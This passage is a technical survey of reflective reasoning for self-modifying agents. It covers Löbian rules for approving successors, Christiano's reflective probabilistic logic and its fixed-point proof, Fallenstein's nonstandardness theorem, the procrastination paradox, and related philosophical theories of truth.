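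A natural rule is to accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X would then accept itself, since the sentence is trivially true when Y is X, but X would also accept every loser. If X accepts Y, then X can win only if Y does, by the definition of winning, and PA can prove this. So if PA proves that X accepts Y, it also proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", which makes X accept Y. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that X accepts Y for every Y.

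The rule that works is for X to accept Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. Losing in one step means refusing chocolate, losing in two steps means accepting a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts itself because it cannot lose in fewer steps than itself. X also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

X always says yes to chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. Assuming that what PA proves is true, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two steps. Then no accepted successor can lose in two steps, so X cannot lose in three. The same reasoning extends to every number of steps, so X wins.

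This argument has the same structure as the one for parametric polymorphism, though the author was unsure how the two were related. Each step of the induction turns safety for n steps in a successor into safety for n + 1 steps in the parent, as the soundness proof for Tκ does. But here X never has to trust PA. It compares Y's prospects with its own, and only the people who check the design have to believe that PA's theorems are true. The argument involves no unknown number and no nonstandard numbers.

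James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses the same chocolate problem with a different rule. A program counts as good if it accepts the chocolate and the theory proves that each successor it accepts is good in the same sense. Payor's program accepts a successor if it finds a proof that the successor is good. The theory can prove from this rule that every accepted successor comes with the required proof. The program is therefore provably good, and it accepts itself. The program proves that safety proofs will exist when its successors need them, but not that those proofs are correct. As in the 2017 result, someone who trusts the theory has to supply that step from outside the theory.

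Payor noted that another LessWrong user had suggested the idea in 2012, and called the solution brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that acts on a proof that a safety proof exists, because the definition of "good" requires the safety proof itself. Payor would prefer an underlying theory that kept better track of proof lengths or of how far self-trust extends, and mentioned parametric polymorphism as something to learn from.

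The rule also depends on the kind of goal. Every program in the line must itself accept the chocolate, so a single refusal shows failure. For the button, the corresponding definition would count a program as good if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that is provably good. Under this definition, a program that always hands over to an exact copy of itself is good if and only if the theory proves that it is good. Henkin asked about this kind of sentence in 1952. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves that the program is good, so the rule approves a line of programs in which no program ever presses the button.

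## Probabilistic reflection and the proof that it is consistent

An agent that acts only on proof can do nothing with a claim that its theory neither proves nor refutes, but it could instead give the claim a probability. Paul Christiano brought this idea to a MIRI workshop and worked on it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Yudkowsky announced the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), where he recalls that the group spent a week proving that one version after another would fail and found one that seemed to work only on an extra day. Their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), proves that probabilities for sentences can include beliefs about those same probabilities that are accurate to within any positive margin.

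The obstacle was Alfred Tarski's theorem from the 1930s that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language. If one could, the diagonal lemma would supply a sentence equivalent to its own falsehood. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) discusses two usual responses. One is to discuss a language's truths only in a richer language. The other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. These sentences include many useful claims about self-reference as well as the paradoxes, and the language cannot express which sentences they are. Christiano and his colleagues thought that intermediate probabilities would be a much smaller drawback, since an agent has to treat most meaningful claims as uncertain anyway.

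### Coherent assignments

A probability assignment P gives a number P(φ) to every sentence φ of a language. It is coherent for a theory T if it meets three conditions:

- P(φ) is never negative.
- P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ.
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

One reader of the announcement suggested a simpler scheme that assigns probability 1 to provable sentences, 0 to refutable ones and 1/2 to all the rest. This scheme violates the third condition. The axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis are claims about infinite sets. ZF does not settle whether the first is false, whether the first is true and the second false, or whether both are true. Only one of these three possibilities can hold, but the scheme would give each a probability of 1/2, for a total of 3/2.

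Every coherent assignment corresponds to a probability measure over consistent theories that are complete, meaning they prove or refute every sentence. We can draw such a theory at random by going through the sentences in order and adding each sentence or its negation, according to its probability given those already added. The finished theory contains φ with probability P(φ). Since each complete consistent theory has a model, we can also think of P as a distribution over models of T, including nonstandard ones.

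### Self-knowledge with a margin of error

To let the assignment describe itself, Christiano and his colleagues add a symbol for it to the language. Here P(φ) is the actual probability of φ, and P('φ'), with quotation marks, is an expression inside the language that refers to φ by its code number. The reflection principle states that for every sentence φ of the enlarged language and all rational numbers a and b,

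if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If φ has probability 0.7, for example, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and likewise for 0.69999 and 0.70001. It need not assign probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') is exactly 0.7. The limits a and b may be below 0 or above 1, so the principle also covers sentences with probability 0 or 1.

A weaker converse follows:

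if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

Suppose P(φ) were above b. By the reflection principle, the assignment would give probability 1 to P('φ') being above b, and so probability 0 to P('φ') lying between a and b. The same argument works if P(φ) is below a.

Exact self-knowledge would require the principle to hold with ≤ in place of <. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence W equivalent to "P('W') < 0.3".

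1. Suppose P(W) is below 0.3. Then some rational number b lies between P(W) and 0.3, and the assignment is certain that P('W') is at most b. So it is certain of W, and P(W) = 1.
2. Suppose P(W) is 0.3 or more. Then the assignment is certain that P('W') is at least 0.3. So it is certain that W is false, and P(W) = 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. With the original principle, step 1 still works, and so does step 2 if P(W) is above 0.3. But if P(W) is exactly 0.3, every open interval around it contains numbers above and below 0.3, so the principle does not determine whether P('W') is below 0.3. P(W) must therefore be 0.3.

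W is the claim that P('W') is below 0.3, so the assignment gives W probability 0.3. It also gives probability 1 to P('W') being within every positive rational distance of 0.3. It therefore gives a 30% chance to P('W') being infinitesimally below 0.3. Yudkowsky describes the other 70% as the chance that P('W') is a tiny bit above 0.3, although strictly it also covers P('W') being exactly 0.3. Numbers infinitesimally below 0.3 exist only in nonstandard models, and *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that standard models get probability 0.

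*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the rule that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. Adding this rule to a modest set of axioms for probability produces a contradiction, through a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is not 1. The proof requires the system to assign probability 1 to the rule's consequences, so a probability assignment might still obey the rule without giving the rule itself probability 1.

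### The fixed-point proof

The existence proof starts with a consistent theory T whose axioms do not contain the new symbol. Let A be the set of all assignments on the enlarged language that are coherent for T. The goal is to find an assignment in A that gives probability 1 to the right facts about itself.

For any P in A, the reflection axioms of P are all the true statements of the form "a < P('φ') < b", where φ is a sentence and a and b are rational numbers. For example, if P(φ) = 0.7, they include "0.6 < P('φ') < 0.8". Let f(P) be the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to every reflection axiom of P. Then P satisfies the reflection principle exactly when P is in f(P).

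1. **A is compact and convex.** An assignment is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per sentence. Any sequence of such lists has a subsequence that converges for every sentence, and its limit is coherent if its members are. Mixing two coherent assignments, say 40% of one and 60% of the other, gives a coherent assignment, because it corresponds to mixing the two measures over theories.
2. **f(P) is never empty.** Any finite set of reflection axioms only places finitely many values in certain intervals. T does not mention the new symbol, so we can interpret it to have those values in any model of T. By compactness, T is consistent with all the reflection axioms together. Take a model of them all, and give each sentence probability 1 or 0 according to whether it is true there.
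3. **f(P) is convex.** If two assignments are certain of the same axioms, so is any mixture of them.
4. **f has a closed graph.** Suppose that Pₙ converges to P and Qₙ to Q, with each Qₙ in f(Pₙ). If a < P(φ) < b, then from some n onwards a < Pₙ(φ) < b, so Qₙ is certain that a < P('φ') < b. Hence Q is certain of it too, and Q is in f(P).
5. **Some P is in f(P).** Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees this for a map that has the properties in steps 1 to 4.

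The open intervals matter in step 4. If P(φ) were exactly 0.3, the approximating values Pₙ(φ) could all be slightly below 0.3. With closed intervals, P would then have the axiom "0.3 ≤ P('φ') ≤ 1", which none of the Pₙ had, so the limit Q would not have to satisfy it.

The sentence W gives a one-dimensional picture of the argument. The table lists the probabilities that assignments in f(P) can give to W.

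| P(W) | Probabilities of W in f(P) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.3 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 0.3 | 0 |

The graph of this rule is a step with a vertical segment at 0.3, and the diagonal line, where input equals output, crosses that segment at height 0.3. If the rule allowed only one output for each input, the graph would jump across the diagonal without meeting it. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point, where input equals output, for all the sentences at once. As one commenter pointed out, his original version covers only finite-dimensional spaces. An assignment has infinitely many coordinates, so the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version from Aliprantis and Border's textbook *Infinite Dimensional Analysis*.

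The resulting P gives probability 1 to T and to all its own reflection axioms. A finite set of sentences that each have probability 1 cannot be contradictory, so T together with these axioms is consistent.

T can be as weak as PA, but the restriction on its axioms means that PA's induction axioms do not cover formulas containing the new symbol. A commenter suggested allowing any base theory that is consistent with the reflection axioms of every coherent assignment, and one of the paper's authors agreed that the proof would probably still work. PA with induction extended to formulas containing the new symbol meets this condition, because the standard numbers satisfy induction whatever the symbol means.

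### A missing mark and a one-way arrow

A reader of the first draft noticed that its main theorem was trivial. The draft used L for the original language and L′ for the language with a symbol for probability added, but the theorem established reflection only for sentences of L, which cannot refer to probabilities. We could satisfy it by picking a model of T, giving probability 1 to the sentences of L that are true in the model and 0 to those that are false, and recording those values with the new symbol.

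The draft's proof established the principle for L′, but the statement omitted the prime mark. Over L′, the assignment needs values other than 0 and 1. A sentence stating that its own probability is below 0.5 cannot have probability 0, because the assignment would then have to give it probability 1, and it cannot have probability 1 for the opposite reason.

Abram Demski, who was working on similar ideas, objected that the principle is only a one-way implication. It makes the assignment certain of some true claims about its own probabilities, but an assignment might satisfy it by being certain of every such claim, including false ones. One of the authors replied that coherence prevents this, since "P('φ') < 0.4" and "P('φ') > 0.6" cannot both have probability 1. The weaker converse also limits which false claims can have positive probability. Demski accepted the reply.

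Another commenter still wanted to know whether a full converse was possible, with strict inequalities in both directions. A sentence G that states "P('G') < 1" shows that it is not. If P(G) were below 1, the assignment would be certain of this and therefore of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. Hence P(G) = 1, and the assignment is certain that P('G') is below 1, which is false. The author who replied to Demski would have liked exact statements but considered the loss modest, since programmers do not rely on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers either.

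G also shows that a reflective assignment cannot be confident that it is reflective. Consider a model in which two general claims hold: the assignment is coherent, and whenever a < P('φ') < b, the assignment gives that fact probability 1. If G were true in this model, P('G') would be below 1, so the sentence "P('G') < 1" would have probability 1. That sentence is G, so P('G') would be 1, a contradiction. G must therefore be false in the model, but P(G) = 1, so models of this kind have total probability 0. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* points out that such an agent cannot start with a small probability for its own reflection principle and raise it by conditioning on evidence. Some coherent assignments are certain of their own coherence and of the general principle, but they do not satisfy the original principle when we check them from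 outside.

### Many assignments and no program

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one reflective assignment, and there are many. The proof works for any consistent T, including PA*, the theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA. Some reflective assignment therefore gives probability 1 to "PA is inconsistent", so reflection makes an assignment accurate about its own values without ensuring that those values are sensible.

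The proof also gives no way to calculate any of the values. One reader showed that the proof does not need the axiom of choice, but no algorithm for calculating the values exists. Suppose a program could calculate a coherent assignment for PA to any desired precision. We could use it to build a program S that estimates P(φ) and outputs "yes" if the estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. With a precise enough estimate, S outputs "yes" for every sentence PA proves and "no" for every sentence it refutes. Now take a sentence D equivalent to "S outputs no for D".

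- If S answers "no", PA can verify the calculation and prove D, so S should have answered "yes".
- If S answers "yes", PA can refute D, so S should have answered "no".

This argument uses only coherence, so giving up reflection would not help. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* draws the stronger conclusion that any computable distribution gives the logically consistent possibilities a total probability of 0. An agent that runs as a program must then spread its probability over impossible worlds whose contradictions it has not had time to find. In his next report, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2014), Christiano accepted this and proposed a tractable algorithm that relaxes the demand for logical consistency.

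Christiano had asked whether an assignment could be reflective about a formula that defines it, instead of about a bare symbol. In *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, Sam Eisenstat and a co-author constructed such an assignment using a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program halts. An ordinary program can approximate the assignment through a series of guesses that eventually settle within any chosen margin, although the program can never determine when this has happened.

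Replacing the symbol with a definition could break step 2 of the fixed-point proof, because T may now prove facts about the assignment that conflict with the reflection axioms. The construction therefore begins by searching for a proof in T that the assignment does not have some particular finite list of approximate values. If it finds such a proof, it gives the assignment those values. T could verify that the assignment has them and would contradict itself, so if T is consistent, the search never succeeds. The oracle determines that the search will run forever, and the construction then uses the oracle to calculate a reflective assignment.

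The drawback is that T cannot exclude any finite pattern of values, even an incoherent one. The authors acknowledged that this makes a definable assignment less useful for its main purpose, which was to let an agent reason in detail about its own probabilities. A commenter on the post was less worried, since an agent could learn about its probabilities by observing them, provided that it did not start out certain of anything false about them.

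The construction does not conflict with Tarski's theorem, because the assignment has to give probability 1 only to what T proves. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers the stricter framework of Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, which interprets arithmetic in the standard numbers. Every true arithmetical sentence then has probability 1, so a formula that defined the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth.

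### Actions the agent will not take

Soon after the announcement, a commenter described a decision problem in which reflection gives an agent no useful guidance. Let H be the sentence "P('H') < 0.1", which must have probability 0.1. Option A pays 10 if H is false and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays 5. Option A is worth 9 on average, so the agent should take it.

Suppose the agent compares options by their expected payoff conditional on taking them, and assigns probability 0 to taking A. Inside the language, the probability of taking A can still be a positive infinitesimal, and the conditional probability of H given that the agent takes A can exceed 1/2. Option A then seems to be worth less than 5, so the agent takes B. Its belief that it would not take A was correct, and it has violated no reflection axiom, because the reflection principle constrains probabilities only to within positive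 rational margins and so does not constrain the ratio of two infinitesimals.

Another participant had run into similar problems and tentatively concluded that the principle was too weak for this kind of agent. A stronger requirement is hard to formulate. If the reflection axioms also had to hold conditional on the agent taking A, they would include the values that make B look better. But the agent takes whichever option its values favour, so it could not have those values and still take A.

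The participant suggested evaluating the payoff of each action directly, without conditioning on the agent taking it. When several such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Such choices also appear with reflective oracles, which *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces to Christiano's logic.

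### Löb's theorem with a margin of error

In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem still holds when high probability replaces proof. Let □ₐQ mean that P('Q') is at least 1 − a. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would state that for any a below 1, if the system proves □ₐQ → Q, then it proves Q.

Two of the three facts behind Löb's proof carry over easily. If the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is almost certain, and when it combines two uncertain claims, their margins of error add up. The third fact, that provable sentences are provably provable, holds only approximately. If A has probability at least 0.9, the system can assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that A has probability at least 0.899, or 0.89999, but not to the claim that A has probability at least 0.9.

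This slack blocks Löb's proof. Let L be the sentence "if L has probability at least 0.9, then Q". Following Löb's steps, the system can prove something like "if L has probability at least 0.901, then Q". In the original proof, the corresponding line is L itself, so the system has proved L, and Q follows. Here L might have a probability between 0.9 and 0.901, so the system has not proved L.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the probabilistic theorem, so a different proof would fail too. Suppose that the system can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that 0 = 1 has probability below 0.01. It can therefore prove "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.01, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. If the theorem were true, the system would have to prove 0 = 1.

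Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic systems could trust one another to within an arbitrarily small margin. The reflection principle supports a version of this. For any sentence Q, a reflective assignment gives the claim "if P('Q') ≥ 0.99, then Q" probability at least 0.99. If P(Q) is below 0.99, the assignment gives probability 1 to the condition being false, and therefore to the claim. If P(Q) is 0.99 or more, the claim is at least as probable as Q. A reflective assignment therefore gives high probability to every instance of a probabilistic soundness schema for itself, whereas an ordinary theory cannot prove every instance of its own soundness schema.

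A parent needs more than this to approve a child. If the child has 1,000 possible actions, the parent needs an instance of the reflection principle for each, and the margins of error can add up to more than 1 unless the parent demands much higher probabilities. The parent cannot replace these instances with one general statement of the principle, because that statement has probability 0. The child will also have made observations that the parent has not, so the child's probabilities will differ from the ones the parent's principle describes. Yudkowsky wrote that a solution to the Löbian obstacle would need a version of the theory that a program could compute and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it, and the group had neither.

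## Why reflective probabilities give standard arithmetic probability zero

The sentence W states that its own probability is below 0.3. A reflective assignment P gives a 30% chance that P('W') is below 0.3 by an infinitesimal amount, which no standard number can measure. Benja Fallenstein proved that this problem affects the whole assignment. If P satisfies the reflection principle and is coherent for a theory that contains PA, then P gives probability 0 to any set of theories based on the standard numbers.

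### The theorem

Arithmetic has no names for real numbers such as √2/2, which might be the probability of some sentence. Fallenstein's proof therefore describes probabilities with a relation between a sentence and two rational numbers, which holds when the sentence's probability lies strictly between them. A complete theory is standard if there is a function f from sentences to real numbers between 0 and 1 such that the theory consists of all the sentences that are true when the variables range over the standard numbers and the relation describes f. The function need not be coherent.

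The proof uses the sentence G, which states "P('G') < 1".

1. P(G) = 1, because any lower value would make the assignment certain of G.
2. By the reflection principle, the assignment is certain that P('G') > 1 − 1/n, for each standard n above 0.
3. For each n, then, the complete theories that lack the sentence "P('G') > 1 − 1/n" have total probability 0. Countable additivity means that the probabilities of an infinite list of non-overlapping sets add up to the probability of their union. It follows that a list of sets with probability 0 has a union with probability 0. So with probability 1, a theory contains all these sentences at once.
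4. With probability 1, it also contains G.
5. In a standard theory, the value of P('G') is a real number. No real number is below 1 but above 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The standard theories therefore all belong to a set with probability 0.

If P('G') has the usual properties of a number in the base theory, we can identify a nonstandard element directly. The gap between P('G') and 1 is positive but smaller than 1/n for every standard n, so 1 divided by the gap is larger than every standard number.

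Step 3 can use countable additivity even though coherence requires only that probabilities add up for finitely many alternatives. By compactness, if an infinite list of sentences has no model, some finite part of it has none, and this is enough to extend any coherent assignment to a countably additive measure over complete theories. The constant c above every standard number also came from compactness. Any finite selection from "P('G') < 1", "P('G') > 1/2", "P('G') > 2/3" and so on has a standard model, but the whole list has only nonstandard models.

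A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* outlined a similar argument using a sentence that states its own probability is 0. That sentence must have probability 0. It is then almost surely false, so its probability inside the model must be a positive infinitesimal. Christiano agreed and asked whether any single model could have positive probability.

The reader sketched a proof that no single complete theory can have positive probability. Let H be the sentence "P('H') < 1/2", which has probability 1/2 for the same reason that W has probability 0.3. Let H₂ be the sentence "H, and P('H₂') < 1/4". It has probability 1/4, so it splits the theories containing H into two sets of equal probability, and a similar sentence splits the rest. After 20 rounds, every complete theory belongs to a set with probability less than one in a million. The splitting can continue indefinitely, so each complete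 theory has probability 0. This doesn't imply Fallenstein's theorem, because there are uncountably many standard theories, and together they could still have positive probability, just as points of length zero can make up a line.

### Where the nonstandard numbers are needed

The existence proof for reflective assignments works for any consistent base theory that does not mention the probability symbol. We can therefore take the base theory to be true arithmetic, the set of all arithmetical sentences true of the standard numbers. Every arithmetical truth then has probability 1. For example, the claim that a program halts has probability 0 if the program runs forever, and the claim that set theory is consistent has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The standard theories still have probability 0, because true arithmetic has nonstandard models and no arithmetical sentence distinguishes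 them from the standard one.

The reflection axioms are also true of the standard numbers if we interpret the symbol P as the actual assignment. For example, "0.6 < P('φ') < 0.8" is an axiom only if P(φ) lies between 0.6 and 0.8. But other sentences with probability 1 cause a conflict. One of them is G, which is false under this interpretation because P(G) is exactly 1.

These certainties are ω-inconsistent if the base theory treats P('G') as a number in the usual way. For each standard n, the assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that P('G') exceeds 1 − 1/n. It also gives probability 1 to the statement that P('G') is below 1, and therefore to the statement that P('G') is at most 1 − 1/n for some n.

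We have just proved that P(G) = 1, but the system cannot prove this. One commenter worried that it could, which would be worse because the system would then refute G, a sentence with probability 1. Our proof used the fact that P satisfies the reflection principle. The system has only the individual axioms, and the general principle has probability 0. The most it can prove is that P('G') is above 0.999, or any other standard number below 1.

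Another participant suggested picturing the infinitesimals through an agent that never finishes calculating its probabilities but keeps improving its approximations. For G, these might be 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. A construction called an ultrapower turns each infinite sequence of ordinary numbers into one element of a nonstandard model, and compares two elements by comparing their sequences' entries at "most" positions. The sequence for G counts as less than 1 because every entry is below 1. It also counts as greater than 1 − 1/n for each standard n, because only finitely many entries are too small. The nearest standard real number is 1, which is the actual value of P(G).

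In this picture, the infinitesimal gap represents calculation the agent has not yet done, which makes the gap much less mysterious. But the participant called the idea "rather handwavy". The construction needs a consistent way to decide which infinite sets of positions count as "most", and no program provides one.

### A lottery over all the numbers

A measure can avoid nonstandard theories if it gives up countable additivity. A countably additive measure cannot describe a lottery with one ticket for every standard number, in which every ticket has the same chance of winning. If that chance were positive, enough tickets together would have a probability above 1. If it were 0, the probability that some ticket wins would be 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, even though one ticket must win.

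In an infinite lottery, a finitely additive measure can give every finite set of tickets probability 0, the even-numbered tickets probability 1/2, and the whole set probability 1. Some ticket then wins with probability 1, even though each individual ticket has probability 0 of winning.

The value of P('G') in a standard theory behaves like the winning ticket. We can divide the values below 1 into the intervals from 0 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 2/3, from 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, each including its lower end. Reflection gives each interval probability 0. But P('G') is certain to be below 1, and in a standard theory every value below 1 falls in one of these intervals.

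To construct the measure, let T be the set of sentences that belong to every standard theory. Any finite or infinite set of reflection axioms has a standard model, since a standard theory may use any function f. The existence proof therefore gives a reflective assignment P that is coherent for T. For each sentence φ, define μ(φ), the measure of the set of standard theories that contain φ, to be P(φ).

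- If φ and ψ belong to exactly the same standard theories, then T proves that they are equivalent, so P gives them the same probability. The measure of a set therefore does not depend on which sentence we use to describe it.
- If no standard theory contains both φ and ψ, then T proves that they are not both true, so P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). The measure is therefore finitely additive.
- If a < μ(φ) < b, then μ gives measure 1 to the standard theories that contain "a < P('φ') < b", because P satisfies the reflection principle.

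All of μ's weight is on standard theories, so the nonstandard ones in Fallenstein's theorem come from countable additivity.

For an agent, however, this may only be a change of description. The measure μ gives every sentence the same probability as P does, so an agent that bets on individual sentences will make the same bets whichever measure we use to interpret them, and it will still be certain of G.

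People disagree about whether rational beliefs should be countably additive. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, thought finite additivity was enough and used the lottery as an example. A well-known difficulty arises when someone holds two such lotteries independently. After seeing either winning number, whatever it is, we should be certain that the other is larger, since only finitely many numbers are no larger than the one we saw. So an agent that knows which number it will see first can know in advance which way its opinion will move, and still have no reason to hold that opinion now.

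### Procrastination with probabilities

An agent's certainty about G matters little if nothing depends on G. The button problem, in which each agent may press a button or leave it to a successor, shows how the same kind of certainty can affect what agents do. Fallenstein and Soares, citing Fallenstein's *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014), say that Christiano's system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

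Suppose that all the agents can consult the same reflective assignment P. Let Later(n) again be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n waits if P gives Later(n) a probability of at least 1 − 1/(n + 2), and presses the button otherwise. The threshold is 1/2 for agent 0, 2/3 for agent 1, and 0.99 for agent 98. The diagonal lemma lets us write this rule in the language of P.

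1. Suppose that the probability of Later(n) is below the level that agent n + 1 requires.
2. Later(n + 1) implies Later(n), so it cannot be more probable. Its probability is therefore also below the level that agent n + 1 requires.
3. By reflection, the assignment is certain of this, so it is certain that agent n + 1 presses. It is therefore certain of Later(n), which contradicts step 1.
4. So Later(n) is at least as probable as agent n + 1 requires, for every n. Later(n) is also at least as probable as Later(m) for every later agent m, and the required levels approach 1. So Later(n) has probability 1.
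5. Every agent requires less than 1, so every agent waits, and nobody presses the button.

The agents' increasing caution does not help, because they all assign Later(n) probability 1. The argument requires only that P be coherent and assign probability 1 to correct bounds on its own values, to within any margin. It does not require an agent to trust a successor's proofs.

The paradox also does not depend on a circular definition of a later press. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* notes that the proof for Christiano's logic does not define a later press recursively. Here Later(n) means that agent k presses for some number k greater than n. The agents refer to one another only through the probabilities in their rule.

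By reflection, the assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that agent 0 waits, to the statement that agent 1 waits, and so on for each standard number. It also gives probability 1 to the statement that some agent presses. The time of the press corresponds to the winning ticket in the lottery. In the countably additive interpretation, the press happens at a nonstandard time.

The example violates the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it. For the property "agent x presses", the probability that some agent presses is 1, but the probability that at least one of agents 0 to n presses is 0 for every n. Campbell-Moore (2015) observes in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* that the construction by Christiano and his colleagues and an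 earlier one by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb both fail the condition in this way.

Only sentences about probabilities need nonstandard numbers, but once agents act on their probabilities, these include sentences about what the agents will do. So an agent could know every truth of arithmetic and still be wrong about whether anyone will press the button.

Participants in the discussion of *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* looked for a weaker reflection principle under which the proof would fail. One suggested giving the assignment a fixed margin of error about its own values, so that it could not conclude that a later press was almost certain. Another recalled a proof by Christiano that if the margin is small enough, no assignment can be certain of such a principle for all sentences at once. The thread contains only a sketch of this proof,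 and whoever wrote the sketch wanted someone to check it. Someone then proposed letting the margin vary from sentence to sentence, but nobody found a good rule for choosing the margin.

### The older debate about truth

MIRI presented Christiano's logic as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable. Philosophers who study truth had met the same difficulty decades earlier. Vann McGee (1985), in *How Truthlike Can a Predicate Be?*, proved that a theory of truth with several natural properties is ω-inconsistent. The theory contains arithmetic, and T('φ') means that φ is true. The properties are:

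- If the theory proves φ, it also proves T('φ'). Logicians call this rule necessitation.
- Truth respects logical inference, and no sentence is true together with its negation.
- If every instance φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is true, then "φ(x) for every x" is true.

McGee considered a sentence M, which roughly means "if you keep putting 'it is true that' in front of this sentence, you will eventually get something that does not hold".

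1. Suppose that M is false. Then "M is true" holds, and so do "it is true that M is true" and all the longer versions.
2. Since all the longer versions hold, each claim in the series is itself true. By the rule for instances, the general claim that the whole series holds is also true. But this general claim is the negation of M, and M is true as well. The theory rules this out, so it proves M.
3. By necessitation, the theory proves "M is true", "it is true that M is true" and every longer version.
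4. But M states that one of these claims fails. The theory therefore proves each of them and also proves that there is an exception.

G follows the same pattern. The assignment is certain of each bound "P('G') > 1 − 1/n", and certain that one of them fails.

Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published the best-known theory of this kind in 1987. In it, a negation is true exactly when the sentence it negates is not, a disjunction is true exactly when one of its parts is, and similar rules hold for "every" and "some". The theory also has necessitation. McGee's argument shows that the theory is ω-inconsistent, but the theory is arithmetically sound because any single proof uses necessitation only finitely many times, and the standard numbers provide a model if we limit the number of uses. PA with the axioms c > 0, c > 1 and so on is arithmetically sound for a similar reason.

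The case for accepting such a theory is that its rules for truth are simple and its arithmetical theorems are all correct. It also proves much more arithmetic than PA does. If we use the truth predicate only to prove arithmetical theorems, the theory's lack of a standard model does no harm.

In *Theories of Truth Which Have No Standard Models* (2001), Leitgeb found that the proofs of nonstandardness for different theories of truth have essentially the same structure. Having only nonstandard models is a problem for a theory of truth because truth is supposed to apply to sentences, and every sentence has a standard number as its code. Such a theory cannot be about those codes alone, since its models also contain "sentences" of nonstandard length, which nobody could write or assert.

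Eduardo Barrio (2010), in *Theories of Truth without Standard Models and Yablo's Sequences*, argued against theories of truth that have no standard model, because adding a word for truth should not change what the numbers are. Barrio also pointed out that if we replace first-order arithmetic with second-order arithmetic, whose only model is the standard numbers, the resulting theory of truth has no model at all, even if nobody can derive a contradiction from it.

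The objection seems stronger against an agent's beliefs than against a logician's theory. A logician can keep the arithmetical theorems and ignore the theory's claims about truth, but an agent reasoning about its successors needs the claims about probability, since they determine what the successors will do. The button example shows that some of those claims are false.

### Probability with a standard model

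*Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) carries the debate about truth directly over to probability. "Type-free" means that a single probability symbol applies to all sentences, including those that contain it. The paper compares two systems, both with the rule that anything the system proves has probability 1. One requires only finite additivity, and the other adds the Gaifman condition as an axiom.

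Under the Gaifman condition, a general claim has probability 1 if all its instances do. "Has probability 1" then satisfies every assumption of McGee's argument, so the system is ω-inconsistent. It is still consistent, and its theorems about ordinary mathematics are true. Cieśliński and colleagues nevertheless consider its ω-inconsistency "almost as bad as full inconsistency" and reject the system as a framework for studying rational belief. They also mention the long history of doubt about countable additivity.

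The finitely additive system has a model based on the standard numbers. Its construction starts by counting no sentence as true. Each later stage counts as true exactly the sentences that hold under the previous stage's assumption. Some sentences keep changing, but others hold at every stage from some point onwards. The model extends these stable sentences to a complete consistent theory, and gives each sentence in that theory probability 1 and every other sentence probability 0.

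This model shows that the system is consistent, but also that it demands little, since an agent can satisfy it using only the probabilities 0 and 1. Very little self-knowledge can be added to the system without contradiction. Adding the axiom "if φ has probability below 1, then it is certain that φ has probability below 1" makes it inconsistent. The axiom implies that P('G') = 1, so by the rule for theorems the system is certain that P('G') = 1, and therefore certain that G is false.

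G also rules out a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought uncontroversial: given that your own probability for φ is a, you should assign φ probability a. Applied to G, the principle requires G to have probability 1 given that P('G') = 1. But G is false if P('G') = 1, so that condition must have probability 0. G then has probability 1, and since the system has proved this, it must also assign probability 1 to P('G') = 1, which contradicts the probability of 0 it has already assigned to that claim.

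Christiano asked about a weaker condition, which requires the assignment to be right about its own values only on average. A later construction achieves this for many quantities that the theory can define and bound, and the assignment can even give probability 1 to having this property. G then no longer requires an infinitesimal. The assignment could give 50% probability each to P('G') being 0 and P('G') being 1. G is true in the first case and false in the second, so it has probability 1/2, which is also the average of the two values. But such an assignment contains very little information about the actual value of P(G).

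Campbell-Moore keeps the standard numbers by giving some sentences a range of values instead of a single probability. She argues that we cannot just ban self-reference, because people can produce it by accident. In her example, a candidate for prime minister announces that he puts little trust in any statement the eventual winner makes that day. If he wins, his announcement applies to itself.

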